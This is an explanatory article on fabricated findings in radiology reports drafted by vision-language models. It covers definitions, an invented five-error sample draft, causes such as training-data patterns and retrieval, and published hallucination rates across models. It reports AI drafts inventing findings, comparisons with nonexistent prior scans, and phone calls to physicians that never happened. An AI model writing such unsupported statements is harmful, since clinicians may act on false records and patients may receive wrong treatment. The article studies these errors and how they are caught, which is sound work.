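# Fabricated findings in AI-drafted radiology reports and how clinicians catch them

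## What is a fabricated finding, and how does it get into a radiology report?

In a radiology report, a radiologist, a physician who specialises in reading medical images, records what a scan shows and what it probably means. Vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and write text, can now draft this report for a physician, who must review, edit and sign it. Some drafts contain fabricated findings, which are statements that neither the image nor the records given to the model support. A draft may describe a collapsed lung in a patient with two healthy lungs, or compare today's scan with an earlier one that does not exist. If the physician overlooks such a statement, it enters the patient's record in a report the physician has signed.

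### What a report contains and who acts on it

The American College of Radiology (ACR) suggests a report format, last revised in 2025, that starts with the patient's details and the relevant clinical information. The findings follow and describe what the radiologist sees. If the patient has had an earlier scan (a prior study), the radiologist compares the new images with it, because a shadow that has looked the same for five years means something different from one that appeared last week. Unless the report is brief, it also has an impression, which gives a diagnosis if the radiologist can give one, the plausible alternatives, and any further tests.

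The physician who ordered the scan acts on the report, and patients can often read it too. The ACR calls the final report "the definitive documentation" of an examination's results. Some findings are too urgent to be left until someone opens the report. One is pneumothorax, air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung. The radiologist should tell the treating team about such findings quickly, for instance by telephone, and then record the date, time and method of contact and the name of the person who received the message.

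Much of an ordinary radiology report does not come from the image. In *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) sorted this material by origin. Comparisons come from previous studies, mentions of past procedures from the treatment history, and notes of phone calls from conversations between staff. Which absent diseases a report mentions also depends on the referring doctor's question. Among chest X-ray reports with no found or suspected pneumothorax, 42.7% explicitly ruled it out when the request had raised it, compared with 9.1% when the request had not.

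### How a draft reaches the radiologist

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a drafting system in live use across a 12-hospital network. When staff finish taking the images, a server receives them along with clinical data from the patient's electronic record. The model then writes a draft in a median of three seconds. The draft appears as template fields in the dictation software that radiologists already use. The radiologist checks it against the images, edits it and signs it. Any wrong sentence the radiologist doesn't remove stays in the signed report, which other clinicians act on.

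Huang and colleagues compare checking an AI draft to a senior radiologist checking a trainee's report. *RadCLARE*, a paper on software for detecting report errors, notes that residents do write the first version in most departments. The comparison is limited, though, because a resident who writes that she phoned the ward has normally done so, while an AI draft can report a call that no one made.

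Older radiology AI works differently. It marks a suspicious spot on the image or gives a score for how likely a disease is. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a current example, which detects suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs and shows where they are. Such a tool can be wrong too, but its error is a mark at a place where the radiologist can look, and the radiologist still composes the sentence. With drafts, the radiologist's work shifts from dictating to checking, as one developer told Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*. There is also more to check, because each finding comes with a location, a severity and perhaps a change over time, any of which can be wrong on its own. (The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised none of these drafting tools by June 2026, though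 practices were using them in research studies.)

### False findings, unsourced statements and omissions

A fabricated finding is either a false finding or an unsourced statement. A false finding is an abnormality that the draft reports but that is not in the image. An unsourced statement contains information the model could not have gotten from its input. Leaving out a real abnormality is a separate error, called an omission, although one incorrect sentence can result in both a fabricated finding and an omission.

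Whether a statement is unsourced depends on what the model received. The system that Huang and colleagues tested received one earlier study and the time since it, so the words "unchanged since March" could have a basis. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models one frontal radiograph per patient and nothing else, so the same words from those models could only be a guess. The unsourced part can be a single word. When Nguyen and colleagues removed such content from training reports, they changed "New large right pneumothorax" to "Large right pneumothorax" because "new" presupposes an earlier image.

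These phrases are true when radiologists write them, with the earlier scan open beside the new one. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains that a model trained on their reports without the earlier scan learns to copy the wording. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) found words such as "unchanged" and "prior" in 76.3% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest radiographs and reports on which many models train, though not every use of a word like "change" refers to an earlier scan.

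### A draft with five errors

Take an invented case. A 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with fever and a cough, and has one frontal chest radiograph. It shows consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, here probably pneumonia) at the base of the right lung, and a nodule about 10 mm across higher up on the same side. Both lungs are fully expanded. He has never had a chest scan before. The model receives the image alone and writes:

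> 1. There is a small left apical pneumothorax.
> 2. There is consolidation in the left lower lobe.
> 3. The consolidation has increased since the radiograph of 3 March.
> 4. A nodule in the right upper lobe measures 18 mm.
> 5. I telephoned these results to Dr. Hale at 4:10 p.m.

The image can show that the **pneumothorax** is fabricated. The reviewer looks at the top of the left lung for a thin line marking the lung's edge, with no lung markings beyond it. A small pneumothorax is easy to miss, and a skin fold can look like one, so a careful reviewer may want a second film or a CT before deleting the sentence. Wang and Li (2026) warn in *HalluCXR* that a fabricated pneumothorax could lead to an unnecessary chest tube. If the reported pneumothorax is small, needless observation and repeat X-rays are more likely.

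A reviewer can also use the image to catch **a finding on the wrong side**, provided they check the side marker. Because the consolidation is real, someone who glances at the film and sees a white patch may move on. A report that places a right-sided consolidation on the left contains both a false finding on the left and an omission on the right. Human authors mix up sides as well, and *RadCLARE* lists unnecessary or inappropriate treatment among the consequences. The side doesn't change the antibiotic for pneumonia, but it matters a great deal when someone is about to drain fluid with a needle.

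The radiograph alone can't show whether the comparison with a scan of 3 March is fabricated. The reviewer has to search the image archive for that scan or see a list of what the model received. Even an empty archive isn't quite proof, because the man might have had an X-ray at another hospital. A false "increased" suggests that his pneumonia is getting worse, and could lead his doctors to prescribe stronger drugs or admit him to hospital. A false "unchanged" may be more dangerous, because it can make a new tumour look like an old scar. Deleting the comparison isn't always enough. Annotators working with Ramesh and colleagues could delete "no interval change from prior CT", but they had to replace "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart's current state.

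**The measurement** is the only error, since the nodule exists, so the reviewer must check its size with the viewing software's ruler. The number is easy to leave alone because it looks as if it was measured. Here it exaggerates the urgency and becomes the baseline for the next scan. If the nodule later grows from 10 mm to the reported 18 mm, the two reports will show no growth.

The evidence for or against **the phone call** is outside the imaging system, in a phone log or in Dr. Hale's or the reviewer's memory. The reviewer's memory may not settle the question, since the ACR allows the radiologist to delegate the call. The sentence reporting the call includes a time, a method and a name, which is nearly everything that proper documentation requires. If the sentence stays in the report, staff may assume that the treating doctor knows about an urgent finding when nobody has called, and the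 record will later support that assumption.

Most of this has happened with real models. In cases Lim and colleagues published, a model called MedVersa reported a pneumothorax that one patient did not have and invented a conversation with a physician in another patient's report, and two other models added comparisons.

The same kinds of error can occur in drafts for CT, MRI and ultrasound, but reviewers have to check for them differently. A reviewer may have to scroll through hundreds of images, instead of one or two, to refute a false finding on CT or MRI. In ultrasound, the stored pictures are only a selection of what the operator saw, so the reviewer may have to ask the operator. CT reports also routinely include measurements and comparisons, so there are more of them that could be invented.

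### What different papers count as a hallucination

Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations, but they disagree on what the word covers. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) describes the published definitions as inconsistent and sometimes contradictory.

Lim and colleagues used a narrow definition, counting only information that a single frontal radiograph could not supply, such as a side view, a patient's history, a comparison or a measurement. They scored their false pneumothorax separately, as a diagnostic error. Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, tested models on single images from radiography, CT and MRI. They counted any reported imaging finding that was absent from the image, plus mistakes about the type of scan or the body region, but not omissions.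 Wang and Li used eight categories, which include omissions, wrong locations, distorted severity and invented details. Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, also count missed findings, and note that nobody has validated a single scheme across CT, MRI, ultrasound and the other kinds of imaging.

Applied to the invented draft, the definitions give quite different totals:

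| Error in the draft | Only what the image could not supply | Any reported finding absent from the image | Eight categories, with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pneumothorax | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consolidation on the wrong side | No | Probably | Yes |
| Invented comparison | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Invented measurement | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Invented phone call | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right-sided consolidation left out | No | No | Yes |

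This is one reason why published hallucination rates run from under 1% to over 80%, although the models and the instructions differ too.

The measured rate of fabricated findings depends on the counting method as well as the definition. For their headline rates, Wang and Li used an automatic check that compares the diseases named in the output with each image's labels. This check would flag the pneumothorax above but pass the consolidation, because the labels record that consolidation is present but not where it is. They used a separate AI judge to look for errors of location and detail.

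Other scoring schemes also have gaps. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces the instructions for GREEN, a method in which a language model compares a draft with a radiologist's report. GREEN has six error categories: false findings, missed findings, wrong location, wrong severity, added comparisons and omitted comparisons. An invented phone call fits none of them. An invented comparison counts as an error only if the radiologist's report lacks it, so a model that never saw the earlier scan would not be penalised for correctly guessing "unchanged". *CRIMSON* (2026), a similar metric, uses "hallucination" only for false findings and treats side, measurement and comparison as attributes of a finding that both reports mention. It rates naming the wrong lung as a significant error and a slightly wrong position within one lobe as negligible.

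### Reference standards, sensitivity and RADPEER

To call a finding false, a study needs a reference standard, which it treats as the truth. Lim and colleagues used same-day CT scans, which showed a pneumothorax in 9 of their 478 patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whose reports mention it. The radiologists' original reports mentioned a pneumothorax in 7 of the 9 patients, a sensitivity of 77.8%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whose reports do not claim it. The radiologists' specificity was 99.8%, or 468 of 469 patients.

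A model with high specificity can still report many false findings when the condition is rare. MedGemma, a Google model in the same comparison, had a specificity of 98.1% for pneumothorax. Its reports were correct for 460 of the 469 patients without a pneumothorax, but claimed one in the other nine. It found only two real cases, so nine of the 11 patients it reported as having a pneumothorax did not have one.

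The choice of standard can also make a correct statement count as fabricated. In the same patients, CT showed lung opacities (areas of abnormal whiteness) in 257 people, and the original reports mentioned them in 156. If those reports had been the standard, a model that correctly described an opacity in one of the other 101 people would have been marked wrong. Wang and Li took their labels from radiologists' reports, so their counts of false findings may include correct statements. Using CT as the standard has the opposite drawback, because readers are marked as missing findings that no one could see on a plain radiograph.

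RADPEER, the ACR's peer-review scale, grades how far a second reader disagrees with a report, without using an outside standard. In ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, grade 1 means agreement. Grade 2 is an "understandable miss", which means missing a diagnosis that a reader would not ordinarily be expected to make, and grade 3 means missing one that readers should make most of the time. The letter "a" marks a discrepancy that is unlikely to matter clinically and "b" one that probably does, so overlooking a large, obvious pneumothorax would be graded 3b. The scale covers CT, MRI, ultrasound and mammography as well as radiographs. However, it was made for human readers, and the ACR form lists only interpretation, perception and communication as reasons for a discrepancy. A comparison with a scan that never took place does not fit easily under any of these, and Lim and colleagues scored hallucinations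 separately.

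## Why do vision-language models report things the image does not show?

A vision-language model writes a draft report one word at a time, choosing words that a radiologist would be likely to write at that point about a similar image. Those words are usually accurate, but when they aren't, the draft can contain a fabricated finding. Researchers have tested some explanations for this by changing a model's training or input and observing the effect, while other explanations are based on inference.

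### From an image to a sentence

In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) describe RadTex, a small model with two parts. The image encoder is a neural network that converts a chest radiograph into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), each summarising one region of the film. The decoder uses these vectors and the words already in the draft report to give every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "there is a small left", it might give "pleural" 70% and "apical" 10%. The software picks at random among the more probable words, adds its choice to the draft and runs the decoder again until the report ends.

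Models differ in how they feed the image to the decoder. RadTex's decoder uses cross-attention to read the image vectors again each time it generates a word. LLaVA-Med, a medical chat model, places the image vectors in front of the text and processes both as one sequence.

During training, the model receives a radiograph with the report that a radiologist wrote about it. It has to predict each word of that report from the image and the words before it, and training adjusts the network to lower a total called the loss:

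loss = − Σ log p(word *t* | image, words before *t*)

A word the model gave a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a word it gave 1% adds about 4.6. RadTex also learns to predict words from the ones after them. *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (Zhao, Xia and Li, 2026) combines the formula above with rewards for matching the radiologist's findings.

The training loss treats a word that the image supports the same as a word that the radiologist based on other information. Suppose radiologists call the heart "stable" in 60% of reports on films that look alike. A model then minimizes its loss by giving "stable" a probability of 60% for those films, even when the patient has no earlier film. The loss also does not weight errors by their clinical importance. Predicting "left" where the radiologist wrote "right" raises the loss no more than an equally bad guess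 between two synonyms.

One error may also lead to others. During training, the model predicts each word from text a radiologist wrote, but in use it predicts from text it has generated. Ramesh and colleagues cite earlier researchers who attribute false findings to this mismatch. Once a draft contains "there is a pneumothorax", the most likely next words give its size and position, because real reports continue that way.

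### Bayes's rule and the wrong starting point

A model that predicted its training reports perfectly would follow Bayes's rule, which combines how common a disease is with what the image shows. Real models only approximate this, but the ideal case shows how a model can read an image correctly and still report too much disease. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after seeing the image = odds before × likelihood ratio

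The likelihood ratio is how often an appearance occurs in patients with the disease divided by how often it occurs in patients without it. Suppose 30% of training reports describe a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and today's image has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, meaning that images like it are five times as common in patients without an effusion. The starting odds of an effusion are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 0.2 gives odds of about 0.086, or a probability of about 8%.

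Now suppose the hospital uses the model in a clinic where only 2% of patients have an effusion. The starting odds should be 0.02/0.98, which makes the correct probability about 0.4%. The model's estimate of about 8% is almost 20 times too high, even though it weighed the image correctly. If the software picked words in proportion to these probabilities, it would report an effusion in about 80 of every 1,000 patients with images like this one, when only four have one.

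Always choosing the most probable word would avoid that error, since 8% is well below half, but it wouldn't help with a more suspicious film. With a likelihood ratio of 5, the model's estimate is 68% when the true probability is 9%, so the draft would report an effusion that nine out of ten such patients do not have. If the encoder extracts nothing useful, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model's estimate stays at 30%, whatever the film shows.

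The evidence that this happens in practice is weaker than the arithmetic. Quigley and colleagues found that RadTex's precision, the share of its reported findings that were real, was higher for diseases that were more common in the training reports. They suggest that a better balance of diseases in training could reduce false findings, and Zhao and colleagues also blame the imbalance between common and rare conditions. But precision also drops when few of the patients tested have the disease, as it did for MedGemma and pneumothorax, so the correlation could appear even if training frequency had no effect on how well the model reads films. Balancing the training reports might even increase false findings, because adding cases of a rare disease raises the model's starting odds for it above the true odds.

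### Comparisons with scans the model never received

The evidence that training text is a cause is much stronger for invented comparisons, because when researchers removed comparisons from the training reports, the invented ones disappeared. Ramesh and colleagues found comparison words in most MIMIC-CXR reports, with "unchanged" in 28.5% of reports and "stable" in 19.0%. In 2022 they edited 103 reports by hand, trained a language model on these to mark the words to delete, and applied it to the whole collection. They then retrained a system that assembles its reports from stored sentences. Such a system can only repeat what is in its store, so removing comparisons from the store was bound to help, and the result is little evidence about models that write word by word.

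RadTex writes its reports word by word. When Quigley and colleagues trained it on the original reports, 43.0% of its drafts referred to a prior study it had never received. After they deleted sentences that mentioned prior studies from the training reports and retrained it, the invented references fell by 99.8%, and a standard score for agreement with the radiologists' findings fell by 4.0%. However, they counted the remaining references with the same word-matching software they had used to clean the training reports, so the count would miss any wording that the cleaning had missed. A sample report from their final model, trained on cleaned reports, still calls the outline of the central chest "stable" and an effusion "residual".

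Developers can also correct a model after its main training. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) applies a method that trains a model to favour preferred outputs over rejected ones. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, a review by Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), reports that this reduced false mentions of earlier examinations 4.8-fold without loss of clinical accuracy.

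Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, object to retraining on cleaned reports. A model that has never read a valid comparison, they argue, cannot make one when a hospital does supply the prior study. Their alternative leaves the model's weights alone and changes its internal activity while it writes:

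1. They took pairs of reports on the same image, one with historical wording and one without, and ran both through the model.
2. They subtracted one set of internal activations from the other, which gave a direction associated with historical wording. They did this separately for several types of statement, such as "improved" and "worsened".
3. They combined these directions in a way meant to cancel out the diseases and keep the style.
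4. While the model wrote a new report, they pushed its activations the opposite way.

Steering BiomedGPT, a model with cross-attention, lowered a classifier's average score for historical wording from 0.2373 to 0.1889 and improved agreement with the radiologists' findings. Random directions had no such effect, which supports the claim that this direction matters. But the share of words from a list of comparison terms fell only from 0.0081 to 0.0079. Steering every layer of the decoder cut that share to 0.0046 but hardly changed the classifier's score. Part of the explanation may be that some steered reports became much shorter. In one published case, a draft that had mentioned pacemaker leads and an enlarged heart shrank to a single line about fluid in and around the lungs.

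The method had no effect on LLaVA-Med. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's design, in which the image enters only at the front of the text. But LLaVA-Med's drafts already contained almost none of the listed words, so there was little to suppress. The study's maps of the decoder's attention are also only suggestive. Attention was concentrated on the windpipe for "endotracheal" and spread thinly for "unchanged". One would expect this if "unchanged" came from learned text patterns rather than the image, but attention maps can't establish what caused the word.

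Invented phone calls probably have the same origin. One real report that Li and colleagues reproduce mentions a page about free air in the abdomen, sent at 3:10 p.m., and a model trained on such sentences will learn to produce them. But these experiments removed only comparisons, so the cause of invented phone calls is an inference. The cause of invented comparisons in CT and MRI drafts is also an inference, because the retraining and steering experiments used chest radiographs.

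### Findings from other patients' reports

Some drafting systems use a technique called retrieval, in which they search a database for similar images and give the model the matching reports to provide clinical context. Those reports can describe diseases that the current patient does not have. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model, draft reports for 100 MIMIC-CXR studies under three conditions: with the image alone, with the image and the reports of the three most similar studies, and with the image and reports chosen to describe different diseases.

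Idoko and colleagues counted a finding as retrieval-induced if it appeared in the draft and in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's own report. At least one such finding appeared in 76% of drafts produced with similar reports and 98% of those produced with mismatched reports. The rate for drafts from the image alone is zero by definition, which makes it a poor baseline. Three full reports mention many diseases, so a false finding that the model produced without them could still match one by chance. The researchers therefore compared the image-only drafts with the reports that the model would have received. The overlap was 18%, so chance explains only a small part of the 76%.

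The wording of the drafts confirms that the model copied from the retrieved reports. Of the drafts written with similar reports, 95% contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's, while none of the image-only drafts did. The copied text included the position of another patient's catheter and the statement "right breast is absent".

The researchers changed only the retrieved text, so retrieval caused the extra findings. But retrieving similar reports also doubled the model's score for agreement with the radiologists, from 0.201 to 0.402. The exact rates may not apply to commercial systems, because LLaVA-1.5 is not a radiology model and missed most real findings in every condition, and the 100 studies came from only 27 patients.

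Idoko and colleagues' explanation of why retrieval goes wrong is less secure. They conclude that the search software judges similarity mostly by anatomy and by how staff took the image, and hardly by disease. For 24 of the 28 radiographs with no listed disease, the software retrieved at least one abnormal report. However, a shortage of normal reports could account for much of this result. Of the 100 test studies, 72 were abnormal. If the database had a similar mix, three reports picked at random would include an abnormal one about 98% of the time, more than the 86% they observed. Their explanation is better supported by the similarity scores, which were almost the same whether or not retrieval had added a false finding (0.944 and 0.941 on average), so raising the similarity threshold would not have kept the harmful reports out.

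Other kinds of retrieved text carry less of this risk. Guidance documents, for example, contain no other patient's findings. In a study that Salehi and colleagues review, a language model answered questions about contrast agents, the dyes that make structures visible on scans, and giving it guidance documents reduced hallucinated answers from 8% to 0%. But even short retrieved facts can lead a model to report more findings. Zhao and colleagues retrieved single sentences and kept those that best fitted the patient's history. On MIMIC-CXR, their system found more of the real abnormalities than an earlier system did (44% against 35%), but a smaller share of what it reported was correct (39% against 46%).

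### Tests with a missing, blank or wrong image

What a vision-language model says about an image does not always depend on the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without attaching them. On average, the models described the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time.

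The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, including a chest X-ray and a brain MRI, 200 times each. Diseases outnumbered normal results and refusals in its answers. This looks like the Bayes example with a likelihood ratio of 1, where the model can rely only on what was common in its training. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that people collect and publish images because something is visible in them, so training data overstate how often anything is wrong.

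Asadi and colleagues also found that models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on standard visual tests without the images. A small text-only model they trained on the questions from a chest X-ray test outscored radiologists on that test. These results mostly show that the answers can be guessed from the questions. A model that can guess without an image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats the comparison only as a proxy for image use, because an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image.

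Why would training produce a model that makes little use of the image? Ahmed and colleagues calculate how much a model loses by ignoring it. Write *Q* for the question, *V* for the image, *A* for the answer and *H* for uncertainty, measured in bits. The best possible model that ignores the image then has a loss that exceeds the best possible loss by:

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

An image can remove little uncertainty about the answer if the question already makes the answer predictable. When the answer to a yes-or-no question is "no" 95% of the time, the image can remove at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty, compared with one full bit when both answers are equally common. Report drafting has no question, but the earlier words can make the next ones predictable in a similar way. After "no pleural effusion or", the word "pneumothorax" is a safe prediction for almost any chest film.

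Ordinary training data also lack examples in which the image is missing or wrong, so models aren't trained to decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by retraining the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples. They then asked it questions with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest radiograph) or a wrong image of a different kind. The table shows the share of answers that treated an invalid image as correct, and how often the model refused to answer when the image was correct.

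| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | Refusals with correct image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Correct and blank images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Correct, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Training only on correct pairs, which is how most report-drafting models learn, raised the rate of unsupported answers across the three kinds of invalid input from 45% to 96%. When training included all three kinds, the rate fell to 6%, but the model also refused to answer about more than a fifth of the correct images. Training with examples of refusal but no blank or wrong images left the rate at 77%, so the improvement came mostly from practice with invalid images.

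In a hospital, the most realistic case is a wrong image of the same kind, such as when staff file one patient's radiograph under another's name. It is also the hardest to fix. After training, the remaining errors were most frequent in chest radiographs, which look much alike. The experiment used short questions across ten subject areas, from X-rays to street signs, and the automatic judge tended to overcount errors. Report-drafting models probably neglect the image in the same way, but Ahmed and colleagues did not test this.

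### Prompts that presuppose a finding

A question can imply that there is something to see. In one exchange in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), researchers asked a model about "these opacities anterior to the right kidney" and attached an unrelated picture. The model answered that the opacities were probably calcium deposits. This is a single example, but studies have also measured the effects of instructions. When Ahmed and colleagues told the original Qwen model to answer directly, its rate of unsupported answers rose from 45% to 90%. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, adding instructions common in model evaluations raised most models' rates to between 90% and 100%. Telling a model that it had no image and should guess made it more cautious and less accurate.

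The nearest equivalent in radiology is the referring doctor's question, which may name a disease that the patient does not have. Quigley and colleagues tried something similar by starting RadTex's sentences with diseases that their classifier had judged absent. The model had difficulty turning these openings into denials, and one measure of agreement with the radiologists' reports was 0.040, compared with 0.336 for diseases judged present. The test was harsh because a sentence that begins with the name of a disease is awkward to negate, and current systems receive the request as separate text. These experiments show that prompts can cause unsupported answers, but not how often a real request form adds a false finding to a draft.

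### Lost detail and errors of perception

An encoder has to compress the image, which can erase small signs. If software shrinks a radiograph 43 cm wide to 224 pixels across, a common input size for older encoders, each pixel covers almost 2 mm. The thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung can be narrower than that. CT and MRI make the problem worse because the model has to summarise hundreds of images. Once the detail is gone, the image provides less evidence for or against a finding, and the draft depends more on what was common in the training reports. Lost detail is a plausible cause of both false findings and omissions, but the evidence for this is indirect.

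Strong general models still misread everyday pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models, and more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text. These errors therefore won't necessarily go away as models get better at reasoning.

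Scores are lower on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a purely visual test of 2,876 questions that people can solve. The best of eight models scored 65.6%, even when one correct answer in three attempts was enough. Neither test includes radiology, and both select for questions that models might fail, so they don't measure how often a drafting model misses a faint line on a film. But a radiograph is a grey image in which the important difference may be slight, and there is no obvious reason why a model that miscounts everyday objects should be more reliable there.

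### Confident wording

An AI draft may sound confident even where it is wrong. Radiologists write "possible" or "cannot exclude" when they have doubts, and a model trained on their reports learns where such phrases usually go. The training loss rewards the model for predicting the radiologist's doubt about that film, not for signalling that its own reading may be wrong. Later training may make this worse. Salehi and colleagues summarise theoretical work which finds that training on human feedback can penalise uncertainty and so encourage confident answers, including incorrect ones.

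Tests on general images fit this account. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent on basic visual entity recognition* reports on a benchmark in which models had to name what a picture showed. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right 47.4% of the time, and every model gave high confidence scores to wrong answers. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions models wrote with an image and without one. None of this work measured the wording of draft radiology reports, so it is still an inference that a firm "there is" in a draft is weak evidence that the finding is real.

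## How often do drafts contain fabricated findings?

Published rates range from 0.3% to more than 80%. Both extremes come from 2026 studies of chest X-rays, which differed in what they counted, what they asked the models to write and which reference standard they used. In the largest direct comparison, readers identified false findings in about 11% of AI drafts and 10% of radiologists' reports. General-purpose models from 2025 did far worse, as do most models that draft CT reports.

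### Unsourced statements in 478 emergency patients

The 0.3% comes from a study by Lim and colleagues of patients with fever or respiratory symptoms at the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital. Five models each wrote a report from the frontal radiograph alone. AIRead is a commercial model from the Korean company Soombit.ai. The other four, Lingshu (Alibaba), MAIRA-2 (Microsoft), MedGemma (Google) and MedVersa (Harvard), are open-source. Three thoracic radiologists then read all five drafts and the original report for each patient, in random order and without knowing who or what wrote them.

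The readers counted only unsourced statements as hallucinations. They marked hallucinations in 0.3% of their readings of AIRead's drafts (4 of 1,425), compared with 5.4% for MedGemma, 11.0% for Lingshu, 12.3% for MedVersa and 17.4% for MAIRA-2. Each draft had three readings, so AIRead's four marked readings came from between two and four of its 475 drafts, or 0.4% to 0.8% of them.

The radiologists' own reports scored 0.1%, a single mark, and Lim and colleagues concluded that the reader had misclassified an ordinary false finding. This score is little guide to how accurate radiologists are, because the study's exclusions, though reasonable, removed almost everything that could have counted against them. The researchers excluded 19 patients because the original report made a comparison and two because it relied heavily on clinical information. For the hallucination count, they also dropped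 three patients whose reports contained measurements.

AIRead's score also needs to be treated with caution. Soombit.ai is among the authors' affiliations, and the three readers are also authors. Blinding was difficult because the radiologists' reports had a median of five words, AIRead's had 10 and MedGemma's had 275, so a reader could soon have learned to recognise some of the sources. Short drafts leave less room for invented content, but length can't be the whole explanation, since MedGemma wrote the longest drafts and had the lowest rate of the four open models.

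The 17.4% figure for MAIRA-2 may overstate the problem for a hospital that gives the model earlier scans, because Lim and colleagues withheld prior images and reports. MAIRA-2's developers designed it to use earlier scans, and according to *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), supplying the prior image and report reduces references to scans that do not exist.

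### False findings in the same drafts

Lim and colleagues counted false findings separately, by checking each report for 15 conditions against the same-day CT. They published the results one condition at a time. Adding up their counts gives the last two columns of this table:

| Author of the report | Readings with an unsourced statement | False findings per 100 reports | Share of reported findings that CT did not confirm |
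|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 15 | 19% |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 55 | 35% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 88 | 49% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 67 | 67% |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 31 | 34% |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 33 | 35% |

The models' ranking by false findings is almost the reverse of their ranking by unsourced statements. MAIRA-2 wrote the most unsourced statements but had fewer false findings than every model except MedVersa. MedGemma had the fewest unsourced statements of the open models and the most false findings. AIRead reported more than three times as many false findings as the radiologists did. A hospital would learn almost nothing from a system's "hallucination rate" alone about how often the system reports disease that isn't there.

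CT is a harsh standard for some of these conditions. A third of AIRead's false findings were enlarged hearts, which Lim and colleagues defined by a measurement on CT. Staff had taken about half of the radiographs from front to back, a view that magnifies the heart. Without enlarged hearts, AIRead's false findings fall to 37 per 100 reports and the radiologists' to 14. The software that extracted findings from the reports may also have misread MedGemma's long lists of possible diagnoses.

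Along with its false findings, AIRead reported more true ones than the radiologists did. It mentioned 78% of the lung opacities that CT showed, compared with 61% for the radiologists. The three readers, who saw the radiographs but not the CT scans, rated its drafts above the original reports. They gave the RADPEER grade 3b, for a clinically important error that should not normally happen, in 5.3% of their readings of AIRead's drafts and 13.9% of their readings of the originals. Some of the original radiologists were working extra shifts during a national doctors' strike, which may have lowered their accuracy, while others may have seen the CT before finalising their reports. Even so, AIRead's ratings suggest that a radiologist who checks a draft against the radiograph can miss findings that CT would refute.

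### Rates above 60%

Wang and Li reported the highest rates, 61.9% to 82.3%. They gave six models 856 frontal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR and, for each one, asked them to describe all the findings, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and provide a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the image). The rates come from their automatic label check, which flags omissions as well as false findings. BiomedCLIP, the model with the lowest rate, only matches images to a list of labels and does not write text.

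| Model | Describe the findings | Yes-or-no question | Differential diagnosis | Normal images, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% | 89.1% |
| InternVL2 | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% | 70.8% |

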